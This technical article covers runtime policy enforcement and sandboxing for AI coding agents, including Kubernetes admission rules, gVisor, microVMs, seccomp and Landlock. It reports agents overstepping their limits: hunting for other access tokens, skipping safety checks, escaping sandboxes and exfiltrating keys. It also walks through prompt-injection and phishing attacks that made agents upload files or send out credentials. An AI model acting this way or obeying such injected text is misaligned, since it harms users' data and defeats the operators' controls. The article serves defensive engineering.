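# Runtime policy enforcement and sandboxing for AI agent containers, and the limits of rules set at process start

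## AI agents, containers and security policies: the background

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and use tools over many steps. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, install software and operate servers, so an agent can also delete files, read passwords and send data to strangers. Operators therefore usually run an agent in a container or a small virtual machine and attach a security policy, which lists what the agent may access. Runtime policy enforcement means enforcing this policy while the agent works.

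Most such rules take effect when the container or process starts, and nothing running inside, including the agent, can loosen them afterwards. But somebody has to write them before the agent runs, and an agent's actions are hard to foresee.

### From model output to action

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that does this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to list the files in a directory. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.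 One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

The shell is the tool that matters most for security. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and runs the command as a new process on the machine. Since a shell can start any installed program, a single call may compile code, run a test suite, erase a folder or open a network connection. Other calls go to separate tool servers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so each of these servers has to enforce its own limits.

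An ordinary server program runs the same code every day, and its author can list the files and addresses it needs. A developer can't write such a list for an agent, because each call the agent makes depends on what the previous one returned. The developer can guess the general kind of work a bug fix involves, but not the exact commands, their order or the text the agent will read. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and finds a basic difference in how they choose actions. In an operating system, trusted code decides what runs next, and errors arrive as numeric codes. In an agent, the model picks the next action from everything it has read, including file contents, tool output and error messages in plain English, so anyone who controls some of that text can influence the choice. According to *Sandboxing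 and AI* (Kingscote, 2026), people want a sandbox to let an agent do an indeterminate number of things without breaking anything.

### A running example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent takes 40 steps, each consisting of one tool call and its result. The agent needs the project's source tree throughout. In step 6 it downloads the project's dependencies from a public package registry, and in step 23 it downloads a missing test library from the same registry. In step 40 it pushes the fix to GitHub, which requires push permission. The machine also holds a private key file that the developer uses to log in to a production server, but the agent doesn't need it for any step of the bug fix.

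The developer could have written down most of these needs before the run, but could not have known the step numbers or what the packages would contain.

### Processes, system calls and containers

The agent's commands can affect files or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system and the one program with direct control of the disk, the memory and the network card. Every other running program is a process, and it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file or a connection. This makes the system call an obvious place for a check. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* defines enforcement as a mechanism that authorizes requests, such as system calls, from processes and users to perform operations on files, sockets and other objects. However, a system call contains little context beyond a path or an address, and nothing about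 the bug report or the reason for the request.

A Linux process starts a new program in two steps. It first calls fork, which creates a child process by duplicating the caller (Linux manual pages, *fork(2)*). The child has its own process number and memory, and it inherits copies of the parent's handles to open files. The child then calls exec, which replaces the program it is running with a new one and gives that program fresh memory (Linux Programmer's Manual, *execve(2)*, 2021). When the agent in the example runs the project's tests, the harness forks and the child becomes a shell. The shell then forks, and its child becomes the test program, which may start dozens more programs. A rule meant for the agent has to apply to all of these descendants, most of which are ordinary programs that weren't written with agents in mind.

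Between fork and exec, the child process still runs the launcher's code, so it can give up access before the agent's program starts. Launchers commonly use this interval to apply Linux's seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which restricts access to files.

A container is a group of processes with their own view of files, network and users. Linux builds this view from namespaces. The manual page *namespaces(7)* describes a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own isolated copy. It lists eight types. The mount namespace determines which parts of the file system are visible to a process, and the network namespace determines which network devices and ports it has. The process namespace determines which other processes it can refer to, and the user namespace determines which user and group IDs apply. The rest cover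 host names, clocks, message queues and resource groups. If the developer in the example starts the container with only the source tree mounted, the private key has no path inside it. However, the processes still share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel may let a process escape, so some operators add gVisor or a microVM, which put another kernel between the processes and the host's.

### The boundary and the policy

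A sandbox has two parts, and either can fail while the other still works. The isolation boundary separates inside from outside, and the policy lists what may cross it, such as files in a particular directory or traffic to a particular network address.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that an outside researcher demonstrated on Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine whose network policy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. The researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked egress, meaning traffic leaving the sandbox, allowed the upload because the destination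 was on its list of permitted addresses. The attack did not breach the virtual machine. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address grants access to every function reachable there, which is much more than the person who listed it had intended.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* classifies the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, with examples from a log of internal incidents involving the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

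The simplest case is an honest mistake, where the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In one logged incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent in the running example might erase a folder of test data that it mistook for leftover build output.

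Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) divides it by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the instruction into the prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, a document or other third-party content. In the example, the documentation of the package downloaded in step 23 could contain a line asking the agent to send the private key to some address. The distinction is less clear when an attacker deceives the user. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send it out. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate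 user, defences that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the attack.

How often injection succeeds today is somewhat disputed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, in a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. By August its staff were more confident. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The phishing exercise is a reason for some caution about that claim, because success there did not depend on fooling the model about who was speaking.

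The last source of harm is an agent that understands its task and is not directed by an attacker, but goes beyond what its user allowed to finish it. One agent in Anthropic's log met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another saw a deployment fail a safety check and retried with the option that skips the check. In the running example, the agent would find its push refused in step 40, come across the private key and try that. Such behaviour is harder to spot than an attack because it looks like competent problem-solving. It may also increase as models become more capable. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Some settings encourage this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security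 efforts* attributes part of a series of incidents to cybersecurity evaluations, which reward persistence in working around obstacles and are run many thousands of times.

Anthropic's list also includes a misaligned model with a goal of its own, which the company said in March 2026 it did not see in practice. The cause makes little difference to enforcement, because a block on reading the private key works the same way whether the agent was confused, hijacked or overeager.

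A person could in principle catch all of this by approving every action, but Claude Code's users accepted 93% of requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. Willison reports that since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most Claude Code plans start in auto mode, in which a second model approves actions in place of the user.

### The reference monitor

The standard test for whatever stands between a program and the things it may touch is half a century old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Any of them might be hostile. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may access, and also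 checks the kind of access, such as reading or writing. Its implementation has to meet three conditions:

- It is always invoked. No program reaches a resource by a path that avoids the check, and this applies to the operating system's own code too.
- It is tamper-proof. The programs under its control cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct. Operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, nearly all with full privileges, and Anderson saw no practical way to verify so much code.

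Li and colleagues applied the test to defences for agents. A rule written into the prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one directory, fails all three requirements. The model may ignore it, injected text in the same input can override it, and its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify. A sandbox enforced by the host meets all three. Checks built into individual tools tend to fail the requirement that they always be invoked. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a file tool that refuses to write outside the project folder, yet in all five of the researchers' trials with a live model the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) states the general rule that where enforcement happens determines which operations it can observe and which effects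 it can block.

Passing Anderson's test does not make a policy right. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on a verified monitor for tool calls, points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Another difficulty is that Anderson's monitor checks whether the user may access the file, and the developer in the example is entitled to read the private key. An agent running with all of the developer's rights would therefore pass the check, whatever had prompted it to open the file. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when another party induces it to misuse the authority it holds on someone's behalf.

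The agent therefore needs fewer rights than the person it works for. File and network rules can enforce some of these limits, and Anthropic describes the sandbox in Claude Code as a way to keep login keys out of reach even after a successful injection. Services must also treat the agent as a caller in its own right. A policy set at launch fixes what the agent's processes may access, and the same limits apply to all 40 steps. With identity checks at each request, the receiving service uses a short-lived credential, called a workload identity, to check which software is calling and on whose behalf, and decides on that request alone.

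## Before the container starts: the isolation boundary and admission checks

Operators set much of an agent's policy before its first process starts. Suppose the developer in the running example works for a company that runs its coding agents on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The developer requests a container by submitting a text file that determines which user the agent runs as, which files it can reach, how much memory it gets and which kernel handles its system calls.

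### From manifest to running process

A text file called a manifest specifies the container's image (a packaged file system holding the agent's software), user, directories to mount, limits on processor time and memory, and optionally its runtime. Kubernetes groups containers that share a network address into a pod, so some settings belong to the pod and others to a single container in it.

The manifest goes to the cluster's API server, which handles every change to the cluster. The server authenticates the sender and confirms that the sender may create this kind of object. It then runs admission checks, which test the content of the request. If a check fails, the server stores nothing and returns an error to the developer, so no container starts. Admission checks use only the manifest, so they can catch an agent that would run as root, but the manifest doesn't show what the agent will do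 at step 23 of its run.

A scheduler then picks a machine, called a node, with enough free capacity. This choice also determines which host kernel the container runs on and which patches that kernel lacks. Operators often reserve some nodes for risky workloads by marking them with a taint, which excludes every pod whose manifest lacks a matching "toleration". A node selector in a pod's manifest can restrict that pod to the reserved nodes.

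On the chosen node, Kubernetes reads the manifest's `runtimeClassName` field. This field names a RuntimeClass, a cluster object that specifies which program creates the container. If the field is missing, the pod gets the node's default, usually runc, the standard program for ordinary containers. A RuntimeClass can instead select gVisor or a program that runs the container in a virtual machine.

The node's container software unpacks the image and writes a configuration file in the Open Container Initiative's format. The file lists the command to run, the user ID, the namespaces, the mounts, any system call filter and the Linux capabilities, each of which grants part of root's authority. runc reads the file, sets up the namespaces and mounts, drops every capability not listed and executes the agent's program. gVisor's runtime reads the same format, so an operator can often change the isolation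 boundary by editing one line of the manifest, without changing the image.

After a pod is created, Kubernetes rejects most edits to it, including any change to its runtime, user or mounts. To change one of these, an operator has to delete the pod and start another, which in the example would interrupt the agent partway through the bug fix.

### What reaches the host kernel

When the agent's test program opens a file in an ordinary container, the shared host kernel carries out the system call; runc sets up the container but does not handle its system calls. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in microVMs, points out that because containers share this kernel, a kernel bug that affects one affects all of them.

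gVisor puts a second kernel in between, written as an ordinary program. Docker, the container company, describes how this program, the Sentry, intercepts each system call and processes it with its own version of Linux's file systems, networking and memory management. If it needs the host for something, such as reading the physical disk, it makes a heavily restricted call on the application's behalf. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ParaCell*, explain that gVisor can use the processor's virtualization features to intercept calls, or do without them and pass each call to the Sentry as a message between processes, which is slower. They also point out that the Sentry is a reimplementation, so it may lack some features of real Linux.

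A microVM contains a complete guest kernel, usually a stripped-down Linux, which handles the agent's system calls. The host gets involved only when the guest kernel uses a virtual device, for example to write a disk block or send a packet. A host program called a virtual machine monitor handles those requests. Firecracker, the monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, offers the guest very few devices. Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in its own lightweight virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes use microVMs to run coding agents on a developer's own computer, and InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker now hosts them on its own servers too.

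Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host kernel each boundary uses. They ran a light job (printing a line of text) and a heavy one (loading two Python data libraries) 100 times each in five sandbox products, and recorded which kinds of system call reached the host. The ordinary container used 57 kinds in the light job and 62 in the heavy one. gVisor used 33 and 41, and the three microVM products used between 5 and 25. Firecracker's count was 13 for both jobs, which suggests that its monitor's contact with the host depends little on what runs inside the microVM.

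The number of kinds of system call each product permits is probably more informative than the calls made by two harmless jobs, because a hostile program might make different ones. System call filters, explained in the next section, limited Firecracker to 55 kinds of call and gVisor to 84. The container product, Daytona, ran with no filter, so its code could try any of the several hundred calls that Linux offers. Microsandbox, a microVM product, also had no filter on its monitor. Its guest kernel still handled the agent's own calls, but anyone who took over the monitor would have had access to the host's entire system call interface.

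### Start times and overheads

A sandbox with a stronger boundary usually takes longer to start. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on a competing design, timed several sandboxes on one server. Each measurement began when a web request was sent with nothing running and ended when the reply arrived. The table shows the median times beside the counts from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

| Boundary | What answers the agent's system calls | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Median time to first reply |
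|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (runc) | Host kernel | 57–62 | Not measured; a plain process took 3 ms |
| gVisor | The Sentry, a user-space kernel | 33–41 | 161 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Guest kernel | 13 | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot |

The medians make gVisor's starts look slightly faster than they are, because the slowest 1% took nearly 1.2 seconds or more. The order also changes once the sandboxes are running. A small web request took 387 microseconds under gVisor, 240 under Firecracker, and 121 in a plain process.

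A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already booted. According to *Aquifer* (2026), microVM operators depend on snapshots because starting a microVM takes more work than starting a process. A new process can share its parent's memory, but the host has to create virtual processors, a network card and a disk for each new microVM. Restoring a snapshot avoids the boot, but not all of this work.

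For a coding agent, fetching the software often takes much longer than creating the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image held three large Python packages, on a host with nothing cached and a fast network link. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. The extra second for booting Firecracker is fairly small by comparison. With the image already on disk, importing one of the packages still took 2.74–7.28 seconds, while restoring a snapshot made after the import took 0.29–0.42 seconds.

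Snapshots help only if they already include the packages the agent will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions, and in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The test library in step 23 of the example would be one such package, because the agent finds out it needs the library only after running something and reading the result.

Operators can also keep a "warm pool" of sandboxes that have already started, but this leaves some capacity idle. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a sandbox service for training agents, reports that runs with a warm pool reserved on average 2.46 times as many processor-hours as matching runs without one.

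Runtime overhead depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. It calls this acceptable because the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to reply. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly waits for a model, but less so for one that compiles code and runs a test suite over thousands of files. Ordinary containers can also slow programs down. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter alternative, measured the Redis database under Docker at about 76% of its normal throughput.

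MicroVMs also work less well on rented cloud machines, which are usually virtual machines themselves. Many of the nested microVM's operations have to pass through the cloud provider's software as well. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting cut throughput by up to 4.3 times for programs with heavy input and output, and lengthened container start-up by 114%. MicroVMs can also waste memory, because the host commonly allocates it in 2-megabyte blocks while an agent's memory use rises and falls within seconds. When Wu and colleagues recorded Claude Code working on SWE-bench, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, these blocks used on average 23.3% more memory than 4-kilobyte blocks would have. gVisor is easier to fit onto rented machines because it can run without hardware virtualization and return freed memory directly.

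### An admission rule for agent sandboxes

None of these boundaries protects anything if the manifest fails to request it. Agent Sandbox, an official Kubernetes project, adds a type of object called a Sandbox for long-lived, single workloads such as an agent session, and a controller program that turns each Sandbox into a pod. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is an admission rule for these objects. It consists of short logical expressions that the API server evaluates itself. Suppose the developer in the example submits this manifest, copied from a test machine:

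```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: bugfix-agent
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: coder
        image: registry.example/coder:1.4
        securityContext:
          runAsUser: 0
          capabilities:
            add: ["NET_ADMIN"]
```

The API server refuses it. The manifest names no runtime, so the agent would run under runc and share the host's kernel. User 0 is root, `NET_ADMIN` is the capability to reconfigure the network, and nothing limits processor time or memory. The manifest also leaves in place a Kubernetes default that gives every pod a service account token, a credential for calling the API server. The project's documentation shows a manifest with several such faults that draws a single error message, about the missing gVisor runtime, so the developer may need a few attempts to find them all. A version that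 passes looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: bugfix-agent
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: coder
        image: registry.example/coder:1.4
        resources:
          limits: {memory: "4Gi", cpu: "2"}
        securityContext:
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
          runAsUser: 1000
          runAsNonRoot: true
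      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      hostNetwork: false
      tolerations:
      - {effect: NoSchedule, key: sandbox.gke.io/runtime, value: gvisor, operator: Equal}
      nodeSelector: {sandbox.gke.io/runtime: gvisor}
```

The agent now runs under gVisor as an ordinary user with no capabilities. The 4-gigabyte limit keeps a faulty test from using so much memory that it starves other pods on the node. The last three lines apply to Google's managed Kubernetes and send the pod to nodes with gVisor installed. Keeping the pod off the host's network also blocks its access to the cloud metadata server, where software on a rented machine can often obtain that machine's credentials. The manifest meets further conditions of the rule, such as a ban on mounting the host's directories, by omitting the settings they forbid.

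A pod may also hold init containers, which run and finish before the main container starts. An attacker could submit a harmless main container with a fully privileged init container. The policy therefore merges all the pod's containers into one list and applies the same checks to each. The project's automated tests submit one compliant manifest and 17 faulty ones, and the API server rejects all 17 faulty ones.

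Some of these requirements are stricter than gVisor needs. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents under gVisor, some of them as root, and gave one sandbox every capability so that it could run Docker inside itself. They explain that neither root nor the capabilities gave the agents those privileges on the host. Agent Sandbox's rule would reject that setup, and the project defends the restriction as an extra layer of protection in case another one fails. Under this rule, a coding agent can't install system packages because it lacks root. The library in step 23 will probably still install, because most package managers can write to a user's own directory.

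The rule's omissions matter more. The listed controls ban service account tokens and certificates but not mounting an ordinary Secret, the Kubernetes object that stores passwords and keys, so the API server would accept the developer's manifest if it mounted the production key this way. The rule also doesn't limit network traffic. It applies only to Sandbox objects, so anyone who creates a plain pod bypasses it unless the operator has a similar rule for pods. It accepts only the gVisor runtime, so the operator of a cluster that uses Kata Containers, which gives each pod a separate guest kernel, would have to edit the rule first.

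### Rules on what an agent may change in the cluster

Some agents operate the cluster itself by reading logs, restarting services and changing settings. Admission checks can also apply while these agents run, because the API server checks every change an agent requests. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) presents a reference architecture for such agents. It assumes that an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection controls everything the agent does afterwards, so it does not treat instructions to the model as a security boundary. Its seven layers cover identity, authorization and admission, isolation, network traffic, tool calls, secrets, and runtime detection.

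The admission layer exists because Kubernetes's ordinary permissions are too coarse. They can allow an agent to change how many copies of a service run, but they can't allow that and also forbid setting the number to zero. Podala Narasimha's rule applies to requests from agent accounts that concern the two commonest kinds of long-running workload. It contains three prohibitions:

- An agent may not change workloads in the cluster's own control areas or in the area where the agents run.
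- It may not delete a workload, and has to propose the deletion as a pull request that a person reviews.
- It may not scale a workload to zero copies.

Suppose an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. The architecture's gateway between the agent and its tools should block the call. If the gateway is misconfigured, or the agent obtains a token and calls the API server directly, the admission rule still rejects the change.

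The rule enforces only the three prohibitions its author thought of, so an agent could still cut the checkout service from ten copies to one or replace its image with a broken one. As printed, the rule also applies only to accounts in the agents' own area. The architecture gives the credentials for changing the cluster to tool servers in another area, so an operator has to extend the rule to those servers' accounts, as the architecture's list of components specifies. Podala Narasimha concedes that a policy cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise, and reports no measurements of attack success or overhead, so the architecture is a reasoned design that nobody has yet shown to work.

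For code that an agent writes and runs, the architecture uses Agent Sandbox with a stricter manifest than the one above. The container's main file system is read-only, scratch space is limited to 512 megabytes, and the manifest identifies the image by a cryptographic digest, so nobody can substitute a different image under the same name. These sandboxes normally have no egress. The coding agent in the example would fail at step 6 under that rule, unless the operator put the dependencies in the image or opened a route through an inspecting proxy.

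The choice of boundary also depends on the cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor and a warm pool, and Microsoft offers Kata Containers. Amazon has no managed sandbox runtime for Kubernetes, so its customers have to install and patch their own.

### Sandboxes for a developer's own machine

Many coding agents run on a laptop, where there is no API server to refuse a bad configuration and the choice of product decides most of the policy. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published in November 2026 by the security company Kudelski Security, compares four sandboxing products: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classes nono as a shared-kernel tool, because it relies on the operating system's own restrictions (Landlock on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS), and Docker Sandboxes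 and Microsandbox as microVMs. OpenShell, from Nvidia, is best known for its policy on outgoing requests, which a later section describes.

Docker Sandboxes combine a microVM with a fairly strict default policy. According to INNOQ's *trust but sandbox* (2026), they give the agent access only to the project directory, apply detailed network rules and use a proxy to hide credentials from it. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) used that proxy with a coding agent that Docker does not support out of the box. The proxy runs on the host and inserts the login key into outgoing requests, so the key never enters the microVM. INNOQ cautions that the product is young and changes often, and that its licence is not final.

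nono's weak point showed up in a test by a German consultancy. For TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, in September 2026, staff built a fake project with a file full of API keys, planted more secrets outside it, and told agents running Claude models to break out. They compared nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two tools of their own. On Linux, nono could not protect the key file, because the file lay inside a directory that the agent was allowed to use, and its network limits needed careful configuration. Claude Code's sandbox restricted writing well but left reading and the network open, and the agent sent the key file to an outside server. None of the four blocked everything. TNG's own wrapper came out best, a result that deserves some caution, since TNG designed both the test and the wrapper.

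An isolation boundary's convenience may matter as much as its strength. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. These users were recruited largely through personal and university contacts, but if the figure is even roughly right, most agents on developers' machines have no isolation boundary.

### What a stronger boundary leaves open

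Docker says users can run agents "without worrying about host compromise", which is a claim only about the host. INNOQ goes further and calls it largely safe to let an agent in Docker Sandboxes work without asking for permission. Of the four features INNOQ credits for this, only the microVM is an isolation boundary. The file limits, network rules and credential proxy are policies, and an operator could apply similar ones to an ordinary container.

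Suppose the developer moves the example agent from an ordinary container to a microVM and changes nothing else. If a package from step 6 contains code that attacks the kernel, the move helps a great deal, because the code now faces a guest kernel that serves only this agent. But the agent can still erase the source tree, because it needs write access to fix the bug. An injected instruction can still make it send the source code to any address on the permitted list, as happened with Claude Cowork even though its virtual machine was not breached. In step 40, the agent can still push a harmful change to GitHub. The production key is safe in either setup as long as nobody mounts it, which depends on policy.

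TNG's container-based sandbox also protected the host but not the container's contents. It blocked the agent's access to the host's files and the network, but the agent ran as root inside and deleted the container's entire file system. Any work stored only in the container would have been lost.

Prasakis separates two jobs that the word "sandbox" often blurs: protecting the host from the agent, and protecting the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems from an agent that can reach the network. A microVM does the first job well, because an attacker inside it would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor. The second depends almost entirely on what the operator lets through and on whether the network controls work. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that got past such controls, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

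If a proxy holds the credentials, an injected agent can't steal a key that never enters the sandbox, so the attacker has no key to use after the session ends. During the session, though, the proxy also adds the key to requests the attacker caused, unless another rule distinguishes them from requests the developer wanted. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) similarly says that an agent with too many permissions keeps every key it was given when it runs in a container or microVM. The limits nono sets last for the life of the process, and its developers have added a feature that gives each tool call its own narrower permissions.

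## Rules the kernel applies to a process at launch

nono's limits last for the life of a process because Linux attaches them to the process itself. A launcher sets such rules in the interval between fork and exec. The method works on a laptop, in an ordinary container and under a microVM's guest kernel. In the running example it can stop the agent from reading the production key, even though the agent runs under the account that owns the file.

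### Between fork and exec

The launcher gives up access in a particular order, because some steps need a right that a later step takes away:

1. It changes user and group. A launcher running as root switches to an ordinary account. It changes its groups first, since it can't do so once it has stopped being root.
2. It drops capabilities. Linux has about 40 of them, such as the right to mount file systems or to ignore file permissions. The launcher also lowers the process's bounding set, a ceiling on the capabilities that later programs can regain. Lowering it takes a capability too, so some launchers do this before they change user.
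3. It sets no_new_privs, a mark that nobody can remove from the process. A program such as sudo normally runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. Under no_new_privs it gets only the caller's rights, so sudo fails.
4. It applies Landlock, which limits access to files and some other resources.
5. It installs a seccomp filter, which limits system calls.
6. It calls exec, and the agent's program starts.

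A launcher without root has to set no_new_privs before it can use Landlock or seccomp. Otherwise an attacker could set restrictions and then start a program like sudo, which would run under them with root's rights. Salaün (2026) warns in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation of that feature, that limits a privileged program doesn't expect could make it a confused deputy. The launcher also has to finish mounting directories before it applies Landlock's file rules, since a process under those rules can no longer change mounts. The seccomp filter comes last because it also restricts the launcher, and a strict filter could block the calls that set up Landlock. Any filter has to allow exec.

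With ordinary containers, the container software sets many of these rules. Docker's *From Hallucinations to Prompt Injection* shows a single command that starts a container with a chosen seccomp profile, no capabilities and the current directory mounted. For microVMs, a Docker contributor argues that dropping capabilities inside the virtual machine would be "solving the wrong problem", because the agent has good reasons to install packages and build containers there. That makes sense if the important controls are outside the virtual machine, but less so if the operator relies on a control inside it, such as a firewall, which an agent with root could usually rewrite.

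On a laptop, the launcher usually runs as the developer and has no root privileges to drop. But an ordinary user can often create a user namespace and hold every capability inside it, even with no_new_privs set. These capabilities don't make the agent root on the host, but they let it reach kernel code that ordinary users normally can't, and a bug in that code could let it escape.

### Child processes and threads

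When the agent's shell starts a test program, the new process inherits no_new_privs, the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter, and exec leaves all three in place. The test program can add restrictions to itself but can't remove any. The launcher therefore doesn't need a list of the programs the agent will run, and those programs don't need code to support the rules.

By default, a thread that applies Landlock restricts only itself and the threads and processes it creates later, so other threads already running in the program keep their access. A child process has only one thread right after fork, which is another reason to apply the rules then. A harness that restricts itself after starting up may already have dozens of threads, and only recent kernels can restrict them all in one call.

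The developer also has to decide which process to restrict. According to *Sandlock*, a harness can restrict each command at launch or restrict itself. Restricting only the commands is easier to add to an existing agent, but it leaves the harness with all of the developer's access. *AI Agent Governance*, a Docker article by Roy and Narang, describes an incident from July 2026 in which a researcher called Cereblab intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent's command-line program, and found it uploading the user's repository in the background. About 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB test repository had left the machine when the capture stopped, including files that the researcher had told the agent not to read. The command-line program did the uploading, so rules that covered only the agent's shell commands would not have affected it. According to the researcher's timeline, a server-side change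 stopped the whole-repository uploads on 13 July.

### What a seccomp filter can check

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call. The filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the position in the calling program, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. It can allow the call, return an error, kill the process, or pass the decision to a supervisor, another process that waits for such requests.

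If the agent runs `cat` on the production key, `cat` calls `openat`, whose arguments include flags and the memory address of the file's path. The flags are a plain number, so a filter could refuse every `openat` that would open a file for writing. But the filter has no instruction for reading the memory at that address, so it can't distinguish a request for the key from a request for a source file.

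Even if the filter could read that memory, another thread in the program could leave a harmless path in place during the check and swap in the key's path before the kernel read it again. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. `connect` also passes its destination as a pointer to memory, so a filter can stop the agent from creating any network sockets but can't limit it to the package registry. Some newer calls put even their flags in memory. One is `clone3`, which creates processes, so a filter can only allow or refuse it entirely.

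Seccomp is therefore best for blocking system calls that the agent never needs, whatever their arguments, such as those that load a kernel module or restart the machine. Blocking them also reduces the kernel code that a hostile package can attack. Seccomp doesn't protect the production key, because a filter that refused every `openat` would also stop the agent from reading the source code.

### Landlock's file rules

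Landlock checks access inside the kernel, after the kernel has identified the file a process is requesting, so an attacker has no separate copy of the path to swap.

The launcher creates a rule set and lists the kinds of action it covers, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to TCP ports. Landlock then refuses these actions except where a rule allows them. Actions missing from the list stay unrestricted. Each file rule names a file or directory tree and the actions allowed there. For the bug fix, the launcher could list every file action, allow reading files and running programs under `/usr`, and allow reading and writing in the project directory and a temporary directory. It doesn't need a rule for the key, which is in the developer's `.ssh` directory, outside all three.

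Suppose the documentation of the package from step 23 persuades the agent to read the key. The agent's shell starts `cat`, which inherits the rules, so the kernel returns a "permission denied" error. A Python script would fail for the same reason. Using `sudo` would fail because of `no_new_privs`. A symbolic link inside the project wouldn't help, because the kernel follows the link and checks the real file. Moving the key into the project would also fail, because Landlock doesn't let a file gain access rights by changing directory.

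Landlock's rules can only grant access, so a rule set can't allow a directory and then forbid one file inside it. This is probably why nono couldn't protect the project's key file in TNG's test. Salaün advises granting access to the smallest useful directories, for instance with separate rules for a documents folder and a temporary folder instead of one for the whole home directory. A developer who follows this advice would keep secrets out of the project altogether, including its Git history. If someone once committed a password file, a copy stays readable in the repository's data even when no rule allows access to the original.

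### What each version of Landlock added

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 and has grown since. Programs can query the kernel for its Landlock version, which was 12 in the October 2026 documentation. In the table, which is based on Salaün, "No limit" means Landlock doesn't restrict the action, though ordinary file permissions still apply.

| Version | What it added | What happens on earlier versions |
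|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files | Landlock isn't available |
| 2 | Rules for moving or linking files between directories | Landlock refuses all such moves and links |
| 3 | Rules for truncating files, which can empty them | No limit |
| 4 | Rules for TCP ports | No limit |
| 5 | Rules for device-specific commands | No limit |
| 6 | Limits on signals and on one kind of local socket (abstract Unix sockets) | No limit |
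| 7 | Logging of refusals, with options to choose which ones | The kernel doesn't log Landlock's refusals |
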